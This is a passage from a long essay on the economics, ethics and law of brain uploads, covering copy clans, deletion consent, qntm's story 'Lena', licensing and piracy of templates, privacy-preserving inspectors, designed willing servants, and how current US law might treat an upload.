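The strength of this objection depends on how fast people learn. An upload who kept her memories and improved by 10% a year would need about 15 years to catch up with the hourly copies in the example, if they never improved. But the group could let one copy in each speciality keep running and learning, and use her as the new template every few months. That would greatly weaken Hanson's objection, which is strong against a group that uses a single template for everything. The group would risk losing her loyalty, however, because a copy who runs long enough to learn a lot can also change her mind about the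 group.

Hanson's other main worry was the difficulty and drawbacks of keeping values the same. As he understood Shulman, values were something like a small file that a large system could share with almost no effort. Hanson doubted that anyone could separate a mind's values from the rest of it so easily. Humans have long been evolving to work in loyal teams, so making them even more loyal would probably make them worse at something else, such as thinking flexibly.

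That argument is convincing for uploads who spend years in different jobs. It is weaker against copies who live for an hour, who share their template's values because they share everything else with her. The group only has to find one suitable person, not redesign anyone. But restarting copies can't make two different clans want the same things, and most large organisations would need people from several clans. Hanson is therefore probably right that shared values would make organisations somewhat larger than they are now but wouldn't lead to a single one that runs the world. He accepts that all the workers in a trade might be copies of one highly trained upload, and that they would coordinate a bit better as a result.

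### Agreeing before the split and at the end of the hour

The dispute between Hanson and Shulman makes little difference to the spur, because under either arrangement she stops running when her task is done, and the justification is that she agreed to it.

The lawyer agreed to the copy's deletion before the split, when she could expect to go home that evening whatever happened to the copy. An hour later, the copy remembers agreeing but is now the one who will be deleted. The agreement shows what the lawyer thought about having a copy deleted, but it is only a guess about what the copy will think.

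It is also unclear whether the lawyer's promise binds the copy. Parfit imagines that his replica, called Backup, goes on trial for a crime Parfit committed before the replica existed. Backup protests that he didn't choose to resemble Parfit and can't deserve to be punished for what Parfit did. Parfit expects most people to side with Backup. A spur could make the same protest about a contract the lawyer signed that morning. Someone who thinks only memory and character connect us to our past selves might answer that the promise binds the spur as much as it binds the lawyer. But a person can be free to break even a promise she made herself, as when a woman who has agreed to donate a kidney changes her mind on the way to the operating theatre.

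A better test is to ask the copy again at the end of her hour and offer her a real alternative to deletion. A clan could try this first with a hundred copies. If they all still agreed to be deleted, the next copy probably would too, as long as her hour was much like theirs. The trial would be less informative about a copy with an unusual hour, such as one who finally understood something that had puzzled her for years and might want to keep that understanding.

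A clan whose copies are really willing could afford to ask them. Suppose every copy who refuses gets a year at full speed. If one in 10,000 refuses, the cost of a peak hour rises from $1.00 to about $1.88, which is still less than half of what a lawyer on an 8-hour day has to charge. The clan would lose its advantage over her only if more than about one copy in 2,700 refused. But a clan that never asked would be cheaper still, so asking would probably survive only if the law required every clan to do it. Even then, every refusal would cost a clan money, so clans would look for templates whose copies never refuse.

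## An upload as a licensed file: the story "Lena" and the ownership of templates

A clan that restarts its lawyer every hour depends on one saved file, her template. Whoever controls the file decides how many copies of her exist, what they work on and when they stop. The best-known story about such a file is "Lena", which the science fiction writer qntm published online in 2021. It takes the form of an encyclopedia article about a brain scan, with no scenes or dialogue, in the flat tone of an entry on a piece of software.

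### The man in the file

In 2031 researchers scan Miguel Acevedo, a neurology graduate. His is the first human brain scan that runs on a computer without soon crashing, and the file becomes known as MMAcevedo. At first, laboratories ask permission for each copy, either from Acevedo or, later, from an organisation he founded to manage the rights. By 2049 they have made more than 80 copies. Then it emerges that other people have been sharing the file and experimenting on it without permission. Acevedo tries to stop them, but American courts rule that he has no right to control how others use his brain image. It becomes the most widely copied scan in the world. By the time of the article, millions of copies are running at any moment, and all the copies together have lived more than 150 billion years.

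Acevedo agreed to the scan before anyone knew what people would do with uploads, so each copy wakes up cheerful and wants to know which experiment he is taking part in. Most uploads of people scanned later wake up disoriented and then panic. Operators value the copies' good mood and protect it by lying to each copy that the year is 2033 and that the original Acevedo is alive and well. Copies who learn of his death withdraw and stop cooperating. *A Literary Analysis of “Lena” from an AI Perspective* (Mercator, 2023) compares this deception to prompt engineering, the practice of wording a request so that an AI model does what the user wants.

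Operators use Acevedo's copies to analyse images, drive vehicles and run machines in warehouses and kitchens. If a copy spends a third of his time working, the quality of his work drops after 200 to 300 hours, and he openly revolts within another hundred. Uploads made for this kind of work stay docile for thousands of hours. Acevedo's copies also respond to "red motivation", though poorly. qntm never explains the term, and many readers will suspect that it means pain.

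The file also goes out of date. Its performance starts to drop in the 2060s because a man scanned in 2031 knows nothing about later technology or politics. By 2075 his English and Spanish are also old-fashioned, and users have to write to him in the language of his day. Mercator points out that AI models have the same problem, citing a chatbot that still named Elizabeth II as the reigning monarch after her death.

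The story's title refers to Lena Forsén, a model whose magazine photograph engineers used for decades to test image-processing software. A reader in the MetaFilter discussion *I am just a science fiction writer* (2022) notes that she hadn't consented to this and that engineers kept using the photograph after she objected. The same discussion covers qntm's January 2022 essay "'Lena' isn't about uploading". Readers had mostly argued about the technology. qntm answered that the story is about desires people already have, above all for a business in which "all of the humanity of your workforce is abstracted away behind an API" (the interface through which one program sends requests to another). The essay's example is Uber, which directs its drivers by algorithm.

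The comparison with Uber drivers fits in that an employer has to see little of the workers, but a driver is less trapped than an upload because he can switch off the app and look for other work. The comparison does explain some oddities in the plot, such as why the operators win over each copy from the beginning. They could instead win the upload over once, save him in a cooperative mood and make all their copies from that file, as Shulman's superorganisms would. "Lena" is useful here mainly because qntm worked out what a society might do with uploads if its courts treated them as files.

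### What a template is worth

Once competition has pushed an upload's wage down to her running cost, owning a running copy of her brings in almost nothing, but owning the only template can bring in a great deal. Hanson compares training uploads to the software business. A software company spends a lot on writing a program and almost nothing on each further copy, so it has to charge well above the cost of a copy to recover what it spent. He expects the same pricing for the labour of highly trained uploads.

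The contract lawyers from his wage model can show how this works. The figures are again invented, with a running cost of $1 an hour. Suppose a company spends $500 million on training one lawyer, by teaching thousands of her copies in different ways and keeping the best. If c is the running cost and ε is the elasticity of demand, and ε is greater than 1, the most profitable hourly price is

p = c × ε / (ε − 1)

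With an elasticity of 2, the price is $2 an hour and there is work for 625,000 copies, the same as for the clan without a rival. Half the price is a licence fee, which repays the $500 million once each copy has worked 800 hours. With an elasticity of 3, clients leave more readily when the price rises, and the most profitable price is only $1.50. If the elasticity is 1 or less, the company gains from every price rise until clients find a substitute, such as a rival's lawyer, a human or an AI system.

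If anyone may copy the trained lawyer, the price falls to $1 and the company recovers nothing. Shulman therefore thinks trainers would need a way to stop unlicensed copying. An improved upload who copied herself as often as she could would drive wages down to subsistence and capture little of the value her training had created. He writes that patents and copyright could help, but would raise great ethical and practical difficulties.

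Licensing has a cost for everyone else. At $2 an hour, clients are together $1.25 million an hour worse off than at $1, which is twice what the company earns. Societies accept a similar loss with patents to encourage invention, and they limit it by letting patents expire. A licence on a template could expire too. The owner would have to earn the money back quickly anyway, because the lawyer's knowledge goes out of date, as Acevedo's does. In an economy that doubled every month, that knowledge might be out of date within a few months.

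### Can a person be under licence to her trainer?

A human lawyer who trains at her firm's expense can usually take her skills to a competitor, but an upload with the same freedom could copy herself and work for every competitor at once. Suppose the 625,000 copies own themselves and share the profit equally, so that each gets $1 an hour on top of her running cost. If one of them secretly offers copies of herself at $1.90, she can take nearly all the clients and earn about $620,000 an hour until the others respond. With this much to gain, a single disloyal copy could make the price collapse.

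In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) suggest that the law might have to restrict a digital mind's ability to sell the valuable intellectual property she embodies, because otherwise nobody would invest enough in training. Such a rule would limit what a person may do with herself. Shulman's superorganisms wouldn't need it, because their members share the group's aims and would voluntarily refrain from copying. A country that refused to enforce licences on minds might therefore end up with its best-trained workers in superorganisms.

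But protecting the investment doesn't require anyone to own the lawyer. Of the six control rights, the trainer needs a limit on copying and a share of income, but not power over her pain, editing or deletion. She could choose her own clients and pay the trainer a royalty of up to $1 an hour for a fixed number of years, and any copy she made would owe the same. This resembles Hanson's proposal that debt can replace slavery, and it has the same weakness, because a copy who can't pay may lose the hardware she runs on. She would still be far better off than if the licence holder controlled everything about her.

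In "Lena", a ruling for Acevedo would have helped him more than his copies. He gave permission for the first 80 duplicates, but nobody asked the duplicates. If the courts had made him the owner of his brain image, he could have refused warehouse work on the copies' behalf, but he could also have sold them into it. Competition would have pushed him towards selling. During the 2040s, laboratories turn away from MMAcevedo because newer scans come from people who ask fewer questions about how their scans are used, or who never consented to being scanned.

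Hanson warned in 1994 that it might be "especially unwise" to treat uploads as property. He reasoned that slaves and other segregated classes have often revolted, while groups who live and trade with everyone else seldom do. This is a good argument about uploads who can talk to each other. But Acevedo's copies predictably revolt after 300 or 400 hours and achieve nothing, because each is alone with an operator who can switch him off and start a fresh copy with no memory of the revolt.

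### One stolen file

Hanson wrote that pirates who got hold of even one copy of an upload could make millions more and secretly torture them into working. Torturing an upload leaves no marks on a body. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that software piracy can amount to kidnapping and human trafficking when the software is a mind.

Copying an upload without permission resembles kidnapping in what happens to the captives, but it is harder to detect because nobody goes missing. The lawyer is still at her desk and may never learn that the thief has started 10,000 copies of her elsewhere. The thief also gets everything she remembered when the copy was made, including her passwords and her clients' secrets, and can question one copy after another until he finds an approach that works. Bostrom and Shulman add that attackers could use copies to look for psychological weaknesses, then exploit them against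 a whole clan.

Shulman expects the incentive to pirate uploads to be greater than for any program today, because labour makes up a much larger share of business costs than software does. In the example, a firm that runs 10,000 pirated lawyers avoids $10,000 an hour in licence fees. The saving grows if the law also requires honest firms to give uploads rest, savings or a minimum wage, since the pirate provides none of these. Laws that protect legal uploads would therefore make pirated ones more profitable unless someone searched for them.

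How easily a thief could take the file depends on its size. In "Lena", the original scan takes up about a million terabytes, which would take some 28 years to send over a connection of 10 gigabits per second. Engineers later compress it to about seven terabytes without losing any data, which the same connection could send in under two hours. The first uploads might be fairly safe from theft because they were so large, but every improvement in compression would make them easier to steal.

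Hanson imagined that uploads would become somewhat paranoid. Some might prefer a physical body with a skull that destroys its contents if anyone breaks in, and without strong cryptography they might not want to travel over a network. These precautions wouldn't protect the copies an upload had left with employers, hospitals or backup companies. States face a larger risk. Bostrom and Shulman point out that much of a country's wealth might consist of trained minds, which a rival could acquire in a single theft. Bombing a city destroys what it produces, but a hacker could replace a population of uploads, leave the hardware running and keep the output.

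Copyright law offers poor remedies for pirated uploads. A court can order pirated copies of a film destroyed, but destroying pirated copies of a lawyer would mean killing the victims to protect the licence. If the court freed them instead, 10,000 new lawyers would need hardware and work, and their competition would hurt the woman they were copied from. Under a law written for kidnapping, the court would at least free the copies first and make the thief pay for their hardware.

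Engineers could also try to prevent pirated minds from running by building computers that start an upload only after checking her licence with a public register. A thief would then need old or home-made hardware. But an upload who had escaped from a cruel employer couldn't run on the protected machines either, unless the register let her apply for a licence without her employer's agreement.

### An inspector who forgets

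People could create, imprison, mistreat or kill minds unseen inside a private computer. Bostrom and Shulman therefore argue that society must be able to govern what happens on any hardware that can hold a mind, including by monitoring privately owned machines. They suggest something like the services that protect children from abuse at home.

To do this without exposing everyone's secrets, they propose that the authorities load a digital inspector onto the computer and give it access to everything there. The inspector would look for crimes, such as a captive upload, report whether it found one, and then discard its memories of the visit, so that the owner's letters, accounts and trade secrets stay inside the machine. Its source code could be public, so that anyone could check what it looks for and what it can report. Hanson's police copies are an earlier version of the same idea.

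If the inspector were an upload, deleting it after each visit would raise the same questions as deleting any other copy after one task, and some inspectors would have witnessed torture just before they were deleted. An AI system that felt nothing would be a better choice.

The forgetting protects privacy only if the report is reliable, because an alarm leads to a second search by people who will remember what they see. Suppose a country has 100 million computers large enough to hold an upload, and 1,000 of them hide captives. An inspector that is right 99.9% of the time finds 999 of these but raises about 100,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in a hundred is genuine. A second inspector could recheck the flagged machines before any human looked. It would need a different design, because a copy of the first would probably make the same mistakes.

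The problem would be much smaller in the early years if each upload needed about 20,000 AI chips, because only large data centres have that many. Inspectors could visit all of them and leave home computers alone. If better methods later cut the requirement to 20 chips, an upload could run on hardware that fits in a single cabinet. Governments would then have to search far more places or restrict who could buy such hardware.

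Owners could also hide uploads from the inspector. Bostrom and Shulman acknowledge that wider use of cryptography might make some crimes harder to detect. An encrypted file looks like random data, so the inspector can't distinguish a saved upload from any other encrypted file unless the owner supplies the key. A running upload is harder to hide than a stored one, because she uses electricity and computing time that the owner would have to explain. The owner might also feed the inspector false information about the machine. Only trusted hardware would prevent this, and publishing the inspector's code does not help.

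Abuse by the state is the most serious objection. Public code lets citizens see what the inspector looks for, but it doesn't let them refuse the inspection. A government that outlawed criticism of itself could openly add such criticism to the list. Bostrom and Shulman's own examples of rules that might apply inside computers go well beyond cruelty and theft, to minimum wages, gambling, prostitution and drugs. An inspection is also more intimate than a police search of a human's house, because an inspector with full access to an upload's hardware can read her mind.

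Shulman described some useful safeguards in a proposal for policing treaties between countries that don't trust each other. Each country contributes members to a joint inspection team, which runs inside an open-source program that protects it from tampering. Any member can raise the alarm independently. The team's messages are all public, and they are short to leave no room for hidden codes. The organisers regularly return the members to an earlier saved state, so that they can't use what they saw against the country they inspect. A domestic version could include one inspector from the police, one from an organisation of uploads and one chosen by the owner of the computer. This would make secret abuse harder. A legislature with bad intentions could still abolish the inspections, so the list of crimes the inspectors may report would probably need constitutional protection.

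A hidden captive can suffer terribly and could be copied many times, so there is a good case for inspecting large data centres, as long as inspectors search only for imprisoned minds. The case for searching every home computer is much weaker, at least until home computers can run uploads.

None of this would have helped Acevedo's copies. Their operators don't hide anything, and the methods for deceiving the copies are described in an encyclopedia. An inspector that looked for crimes would have had none to report, because the courts had already decided that this treatment wasn't a crime.

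### Which parts of the story depend on what

Some of what happens to Acevedo's copies follows from the cost of running them, and some from what courts and legislatures decided.

| Assumption in "Lena" | Kind | If AI did the same work more cheaply |
|---|---|---|
| A copy's work is worth more than his running cost | Economic | Fails for ordinary jobs |
| Firms use an outdated scan because it is free and they know how he behaves | Economic | Fails for ordinary jobs, may hold for research |
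| Acevedo has no right to control his brain image | Legal | Unaffected |
| The copies have no rights, so operators may deceive and coerce them | Legal | Unaffected |
| Laboratories can use scans of people who never consented | Legal | Unaffected, though there is less money in it |

AI systems already analyse images and drive taxis, so the story's economic assumptions look weak for much of the work that Acevedo's copies do. If AI drafted contracts for less than it costs to run the lawyer, her owner couldn't add a licence fee, nobody would spend $500 million on training her, and pirates would lose interest in her labour.

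They might still want her for other purposes. Historians in the story use MMAcevedo to study how people spoke and thought in 2031, and an AI system might be a poor substitute for that. Somebody could steal a politician's template for the secrets in it, or an enemy's to hurt him. Thieves could also threaten to start a copy of the lawyer and torture it unless her family paid a ransom. If the family paid and were told that the file had been deleted, they couldn't check.

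## Workers selected or designed to want to serve

The operators in "Lena" lie to Acevedo's copies because a copy who learned the truth would stop cooperating. A firm would have less trouble with an upload who knew what her life would be like and wanted it anyway. Caviola calls such an upload a willing servant. It is content to be owned, to have few rights, and to be shut down when its owner has finished with it. Nobody has to threaten or deceive a willing servant, so anyone who objects to using one has to explain what is wrong with letting people do what they want.

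### Choosing, copying and editing

Suppose a firm offers 10,000 applicants the chance to become uploads who must do whatever work it gives them, are paid only enough to cover their running costs, and can never leave. The firm explains these terms honestly, and everyone refuses except one applicant, Joan. The firm scans her and starts a million copies, each of whom sincerely says she is glad to serve.

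In this case the firm looked for a compliant person before it scanned anybody. It changed nobody's desires, and the applicants who refused went home. The firm could instead scan all 10,000 applicants, put the uploads to work, and make more copies only of those who liked it. Those who refused would then be uploads, perhaps with no bodies to go back to and no hardware except the firm's. Or the firm could scan anyone and edit her until she wanted to serve.

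Choosing when to copy someone, as Shulman's superorganisms do, can also have some of the same effects as editing their mind. In chapter 11 of *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom describes a typical short-lived worker, who remembers coming top of his class, taking a holiday, sleeping well, and then listening to a rousing speech and stirring music. On another day he might have asked for a raise, but his employer has made sure, without altering any of his desires, that he never has such a day.

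Editing an upload's desires might not require much understanding of how the brain produces them, because an engineer could try random changes on thousands of copies and keep one that became willing to serve.

### Bostrom's voluntary slaves

Bostrom doubts that it matters much whether working digital minds are slaves or free labourers, since at subsistence wages neither has anything left after upkeep. If regulation raised wages, investors would prefer to create workers who were happy with less. With enough selection, and perhaps some editing, they could get workers who chose to give any surplus back to their owners.

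A commenter on *Superintelligence 18*, a post for an online group reading the book, called it fanciful to select workers for their willingness to give away their wages, because workers near subsistence have hardly anything to give. They would have little to give in an unregulated market, but Bostrom used the example to show what could happen if a law raised wages. A government that wanted to help these workers would have to stop them from giving their money away.

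A better objection in the same discussion is that most people in history were poor, but their lives were unlike those of slaves. Bostrom's comparison covers only income. A free worker can also refuse a task, forbid edits to her mind, or leave, and these freedoms become important if she no longer wants to serve.

A firm could also select for the wrong trait. Another commenter pointed out that egoists who don't identify with their copies would agree to be copied with almost no guarantees about how the copies would live. But each copy would also be an egoist, and he would be the one who had to serve, so a firm that only asked applicants for permission to copy them might end up with a million angry workers.

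### Would willing workers enjoy their lives?

People can want something without enjoying it, as when an addict craves a drug that no longer gives him pleasure. Bostrom expects it to be easy to change an upload's mood with the digital equivalent of drugs or brain surgery. It would then be hard to tell from her surroundings how she felt. The owners of capital would choose whichever mood made her most productive.

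Nobody knows which mood would make uploads most productive. People around the world rate their own happiness at an average of about 3.1 on a scale from 1 to 4, which suggests that being fairly happy was useful to our ancestors. But Bostrom points out that it may have been useful because cheerful people seemed healthy and successful, which made them popular. An employer might not care whether uploads are popular, and might prefer workers who are anxious about making mistakes. Bostrom compares the worst case to running uphill on a treadmill with the next break 49 years away. In the best case, joyful eagerness is the most productive mood, and uploads work in virtual palaces. He sees no compelling reason to expect uploads to be as happy as human workers have been.

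Even in the worst case, an upload might say that she wanted to keep working. To guard against "engineered consent to misery", Bostrom and Shulman propose that we try not to create a mind that is likely to be miserable, even if it would approve of having been created.

Competition might eventually remove conscious experience. *Superintelligence 18* summarises Bostrom's argument that minds could outsource more and more of their thinking, and that consciousness might disappear if it didn't help them earn a living. Earth could then have an advanced civilisation with no conscious beings to benefit from it.

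Chalmers's argument that consciousness would survive gradual replacement offers little reassurance here, because he assumes that each chip does exactly what the old neuron did. A firm that replaced parts of an upload with faster programs would only need to preserve what was useful for the job. The upload might remain conscious anyway if good judgment depends on consciousness, but the firm would have no reason to check.

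### Is it wrong to create someone who wants to serve?

The philosopher Steve Petersen has written the main defence of designed servants. In *The ethics of robot servitude* (2007), he imagines robots that are persons in every way that matters morally, and that engineers built from scratch to love doing laundry. Humans enjoy food because evolution made them that way, and Petersen doesn't think a desire is less genuine because an engineer designed it. Clean laundry is the robot's own goal as well as the family's, so a family that lets it do the washing isn't using it merely as a means. He doesn't think anyone could own such a robot. If it reasoned its way out of its love of laundry, forcing it to continue would be slavery.

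*Designing People to Serve* (Petersen, 2011) asks whether people designed to want to serve could complain about being created that way. Petersen imagines a machine with one button that makes a person who loves laundry and another that makes a sculptor. Even if the laundry lover's life is less fulfilling, she can't say that we should have pressed the other button for her sake, because that would have created somebody else. Petersen accepts that it might be wrong to create the laundry lover instead of the sculptor. But he thinks we may create both, because if that were wrong, it would also be wrong to let animals breed, since their pleasures are simpler than hers. He admits that he sometimes can't shake the feeling that something about all this is "ethically fishy".

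In *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, Schwitzgebel and Garza (2020) argue that a happy servant may lack self-respect. One of their examples is Robo-Jeeves, a butler who would gladly burn off his legs to make his owner smile. His life matters as much as his owner's, but his designers have made him unable to see this. Schwitzgebel and Garza want designers to give any AI with the moral status of a human a proper sense of its own worth, and enough time and experience to explore other values and perhaps reject the ones it started with.

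Schwitzgebel and Garza illustrate the need for time with two space probes. Sun Probe is a conscious machine whose first thought is to dive into the Sun on a scientific mission that will kill it, and it dies in ecstasy. Second Probe grows up with robot parents, goes to school, decides to become a solar scientist, and then makes the same dive for the same reasons. They think Second Probe's choice is more fully its own, because it had a chance to want something else.

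A worker in a humble job can have plenty of self-respect. Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Against Designing “Safe” and “Aligned” AI Persons (Even If They’re Happy)*, describes a man who has cleaned his university's cafeteria since the 1980s, likes the work, and rides his motorcycle through the desert at weekends. A worker like him wouldn't give up the motorcycle just because somebody else wanted it, and would quit if conditions got bad. Schwitzgebel acknowledges that this argument won't persuade classical utilitarians, who care only about pleasure and suffering.

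*Against Willing Servitude* (Bales 2024) makes the most detailed case against Petersen. The servants Bales considers are happy, free to leave, and never asked to do anything immoral, but he argues that creating them still impairs their autonomy, or ability to govern themselves. Such a servant vacuums because a human wants a clean room. All its desires are about serving, and it has them because they suit the people who made it.

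Bales answers the question of who could complain by arguing that an act can be wrong even if it leaves nobody worse off. A husband who secretly changes his wife's restaurant order to something healthier may wrong her without harming her. A couple who have a child in order to sell it into slavery act wrongly even if the child's life is worth living.

Neither example quite fits Petersen's robot. The wife already existed and had ordered something else, and the child would presumably hate being a slave. The self-respect objection is convincing for Robo-Jeeves, who values himself only as a means to his owner's happiness, but much weaker for a robot that loves laundry for its own sake and can leave.

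### Turning an upload into a willing servant

Caviola contrasts willing servants with self-determining digital minds, which want to run their own lives and object to being owned or switched off. He puts digital versions of humans in the second group. An upload of a lawyer would belong there because copying her brain also copies her desires. She may love her husband, look forward to retirement and fear death. To make her content as someone's property, an editor would have to remove these desires or overwhelm them with stronger ones. Her desires may also be hard to separate from her skills, since the pride that makes her careful with a client's contract may also make her hate being owned.

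Petersen's defence doesn't cover uploads edited to want to serve, because he limits it to minds that have servile desires from the beginning. He calls it "uncontroversially wrong" to give an existing person such desires against her will. Bales also sets brainwashing aside, but he discusses a case by the philosopher Alfred Mele that applies well to edited uploads. In it, Beth is a graduate student who is happy but not very industrious. Her dean hypnotises her until she is psychologically just like Ann, the hardest worker in the department. Beth now wants the same things as Ann, but only because the dean changed her.

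An owner might try to avoid the problem by editing the lawyer's file before he starts it. The original lawyer would carry on with her life, and the edited copy would never want to be free. Whether he has wronged an existing person then depends on whether the copy is the lawyer. If she is, he has changed the lawyer's desires against her will, just as the dean changed Beth's. If the copy is somebody new, Petersen's defence might apply to her. But she would still remember forty years of wanting other things, and the owner would have used the lawyer's memories without permission. If all he wants is a mind with no desire for freedom, he could try to build an AI instead.

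Some edits are harmless, as when the lawyer asks an engineer to remove her craving for cigarettes or make her less easily bored. Asking her afterwards whether she is pleased isn't enough, because the edit itself could make her say yes. A better safeguard is to keep an unedited copy, show that copy how the edited one lives, and let her reverse the change. The lawyer must also be able to refuse the edit without losing her hardware. Removing her wish to leave would be especially dangerous, because she would then have no reason to report that the edit had been a mistake.

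### The happy slave

Political philosophers have long discussed the problem of the happy slave. Isaiah Berlin pointed out that if freedom only means being able to do what one wants, a tyrant could free his subjects by conditioning them to want less. Jon Elster and Amartya Sen wrote about adaptive preferences, which people form because they are used to having few options. Elster's example is the fox in the fable, who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Sen warned that very poor people may say they are satisfied because they have learned to take pleasure in small mercies. Bales uses Thomas Hill's related case of a wife so devoted to her husband that she buys the clothes he prefers and invites the guests he wants to see.

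One way to test for adaptive preferences is to give people more options and see whether they start to want different things. A wife who has always let her husband choose their guests might find she has strong opinions about them once she has her own income. The same test could show that an upload had become docile only because she had spent years on a firm's servers with nowhere else to go.

But it would reveal nothing about Joan, who had other options when she applied and turned them down. Her preferences didn't adapt to the job, because the firm searched until it found someone whose preferences already suited it, then filled its workforce with copies of her. Her copies look just like workers who have learned to expect nothing, but giving Joan's copies more options wouldn't change what they want.

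Slaveholders in the American South often falsely claimed that their slaves were content, even as many ran away. Frederick Douglass, who escaped from slavery in Maryland, wrote in 1845 that to make a contented slave, an owner had to make a thoughtless one. An owner of uploads wouldn't have to make anyone thoughtless if he could find one thoughtful person, such as Joan, who was content to serve. He could copy her a million times, and the copies might really be content.

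The philosopher Philip Pettit thinks a slave with a kind master is unfree because the master could stop being kind at any time. By this standard, Joan's copies are unfree however happy they are, because they have to do whatever the firm decides and can never leave. Pettit's objection is also easier to turn into law, since a court can more easily find out whether a worker is allowed to leave than whether her desires are really her own.

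### What a million consents are worth

Bostrom and Shulman hold that nobody should make a digital mind work without its informed consent if it can give such consent. They add that consent isn't always enough, especially if it was engineered or if one unusually compliant individual can copy itself to form "an enormous exploited underclass". The worry about copying therefore applies to Joan, even though nobody edited her. Bostrom and Shulman don't think it is generally wrong to design an AI with particular motivations.

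A million identical answers from copies of one person are barely better evidence than one answer. Suppose one applicant in 20,000 really wants a life of service, and another accepts because she is depressed or has misunderstood the terms. The firm can expect about one acceptance from its 10,000 applicants, and that acceptance is as likely as not to be a mistake. If Joan accepted by mistake, the firm has made a million people who will regret it, possibly all at about the same time. Asking her again a month later would help. If nine in ten of the mistaken applicants changed their minds by then, the chance that a second yes was also a mistake would be about 9%.

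Even if Joan means it, her consent doesn't show that the terms are fair. If the firm couldn't copy her, it would need 10 billion applicants, more than the world's population, to find a million people like her. To hire a million people from a workforce of 100 million, it would have to improve its offer until one person in a hundred accepted, perhaps by adding wages, holidays and the right to leave. When firms can't copy workers, the people who refuse a bad job force employers to improve it for those who accept. Because the firm can copy Joan, the other 9,999 applicants have no such influence.

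An unpopular way of life isn't necessarily unfair, however. Few women want to be nuns, and most people don't think convents exploit those who do. But the Catholic Church requires at least a year as a novice and three years under temporary vows before a nun can take permanent ones, and even then she can ask to be released. Joan's copies get no trial period and can't leave. Schwitzgebel and Garza also think such minds should have time to reconsider their values, which the copies would never get if the firm started each of them afresh every morning.

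The rule against leaving is the easiest part of the arrangement to criticise. It affects only copies who have changed their minds, so if the copies really want to stay, the firm loses nothing by letting them leave. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that the law shouldn't enforce a contract in which someone sells himself into slavery, because we respect people's choices for the sake of their freedom, and this choice gives it up. His argument is stronger for the copies, because the firm wants to hold them to a promise Joan made before they existed.

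A copy who left would also need money to run somewhere else. Suppose other uploads charge $3 an hour for the same work and Joan's copies do it for their running cost of $1. Together, Joan's copies save the firm $2 million an hour, or save its clients that much if competition lowers the price, and get none of it themselves. If the firm paid them more, they might hand the money back, like Bostrom's voluntary slaves. A law could instead require the firm to pay 10 cents into a fund for every hour a copy runs, which she could use only if she left. After ten years' service, the fund would pay for one year on her own hardware, though most copies might never use it.

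## The status of an upload under present law

No legislature has passed a law written for uploads. Until one does, courts would have to use rules made for corpses, cell samples, animals, software and companies. A fund for uploaded workers who want to leave their jobs would also need a new statute.

Suppose an architect named Nora lives in Utah with her husband. She owns a house, has $400,000 in savings, and has signed a contract with a firm to preserve her brain when she dies. She dies, and the firm does so. Some years later a company scans the brain slice by slice and starts running the upload, who remembers being Nora, asks for her husband and wants to go home.

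### Her estate and her contracts

American states generally define death as the irreversible end of either breathing and circulation or all functions of the brain. A lawyer for the upload could argue that Nora's death was reversible, since she is now talking. But her original brain has been cut into thin slices and will never work again. The argument succeeds only if a court accepts the upload as a continuation of that brain, and philosophers disagree about whether it is.

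Meanwhile Nora's executor has paid her debts, passed the house and savings to her husband, and closed the estate. Courts can be strict about reopening matters settled after a legal death, even for a living human. An Ohio court declared Donald Miller dead in 1994 after he disappeared. In 2013 he appeared before a judge and asked to be declared alive, but the judge refused because Ohio law allowed only three years to challenge a death ruling.

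Nora's contracts to design buildings herself ended when she died. If a publisher owes royalties on a handbook she wrote, it pays her heirs. Her marriage ended too, and her husband may have remarried. The upload starts with nothing, though she doesn't owe Nora's debts.

Nora could have planned for this by putting money in a trust. A private trust normally needs a beneficiary who can enforce it in court, and Nora's upload couldn't do that unless the law recognised her. The law makes an exception for pets. The Nonhuman Rights Project, an American group that brings lawsuits for animals, points out that Utah's statute on pet trusts treats pets like legal persons, but only to ensure that money left for their care is spent on it. Utah has no such statute for uploads. Nora could instead leave her savings to a friend as trustee, with instructions to pay a hosting company. The friend could sue if the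 company broke its agreement, but the upload would depend on the friend's loyalty, and the friend would eventually die.

### The preserved brain and the scan

Alcor, a cryonics organisation in Arizona, receives its members' bodies or heads as anatomical gifts, under the same kind of law that lets people leave their bodies to medical schools. Courts enforce these gifts. When Orville Richardson's brother and sister buried him in Iowa in 2009, Alcor sued, and in 2010 an appeals court ordered them to let Alcor exhume his body.

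Alcor's standard agreement doesn't guarantee revival and leaves Alcor to judge in good faith when an attempt would be in the member's interests. Members can attach a statement of how they would like to be revived, and Alcor undertakes to be guided by it where possible. Nora could write that she never wants to be an upload, or that she agrees to only one copy. Such a statement is worth writing because it will be the best evidence of her consent. But a promise to attempt revival doesn't cover how whoever wakes up should be treated. The promise was made to Nora, and it's unclear who could sue over it after her estate closes. If the preservation firm sells the brain or goes bankrupt, the company that makes the scan may have promised her nothing.

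The nearest precedent on who owns the scan is *Moore v. Regents of the University of California*, which the California Supreme Court decided in 1990. Doctors at UCLA had removed John Moore's spleen to treat his leukaemia. His physician, David Golde, then used cells from it to develop a cell line of considerable commercial value, which the university patented. Golde kept asking Moore to return to give more samples without telling him why. The court ruled that Moore could sue because Golde had hidden his financial interest when he asked for consent. But it refused to treat the cells as Moore's stolen property. It feared that researchers would face lawsuits over any sample with an uncertain history, and it considered the patented cell line distinct from the cells in Moore's body because the line was a product of the researchers' work.

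A company could say the same about Nora's scan, which took far more work to make than a cell line. On this reasoning, Nora never owned the file or a share of its earnings, and neither do her heirs. They might have a claim if the company scanned her without proper consent, but a court would normally award them money and let the company keep the file. The court that rules against Acevedo in "Lena" goes only a little further.

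The California judges in *Moore* said they weren't deciding that removed cells can never be property, and nobody suggested that Moore's cell line had interests of its own. The case is therefore a fair guide to a dispute between the heirs and the company over a stored file, but a poor one once the upload is running and objects.

The heirs may have a better claim to her voice. According to Orrick, a law firm that tracks state AI laws, a Tennessee law lets people sue anyone who knowingly makes an individual's voice or likeness available without authorisation. Tennessee lets these rights pass to heirs. Nora's husband could conceivably use them to stop the company from selling conversations with the upload. The upload couldn't use them herself unless a court accepted that she was Nora.

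### Do the new laws on AI cover her?

At least nine American states have recently passed or considered laws that deny legal personhood to AI, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). None of the laws and bills discussed below mentions uploads, so their effect on uploads depends on how each defines what it excludes from personhood.

| State | Stage reached | What can't be a person | Would it cover an upload? |
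|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho | In force since 2022 | AI and inanimate objects, both undefined | Probably |
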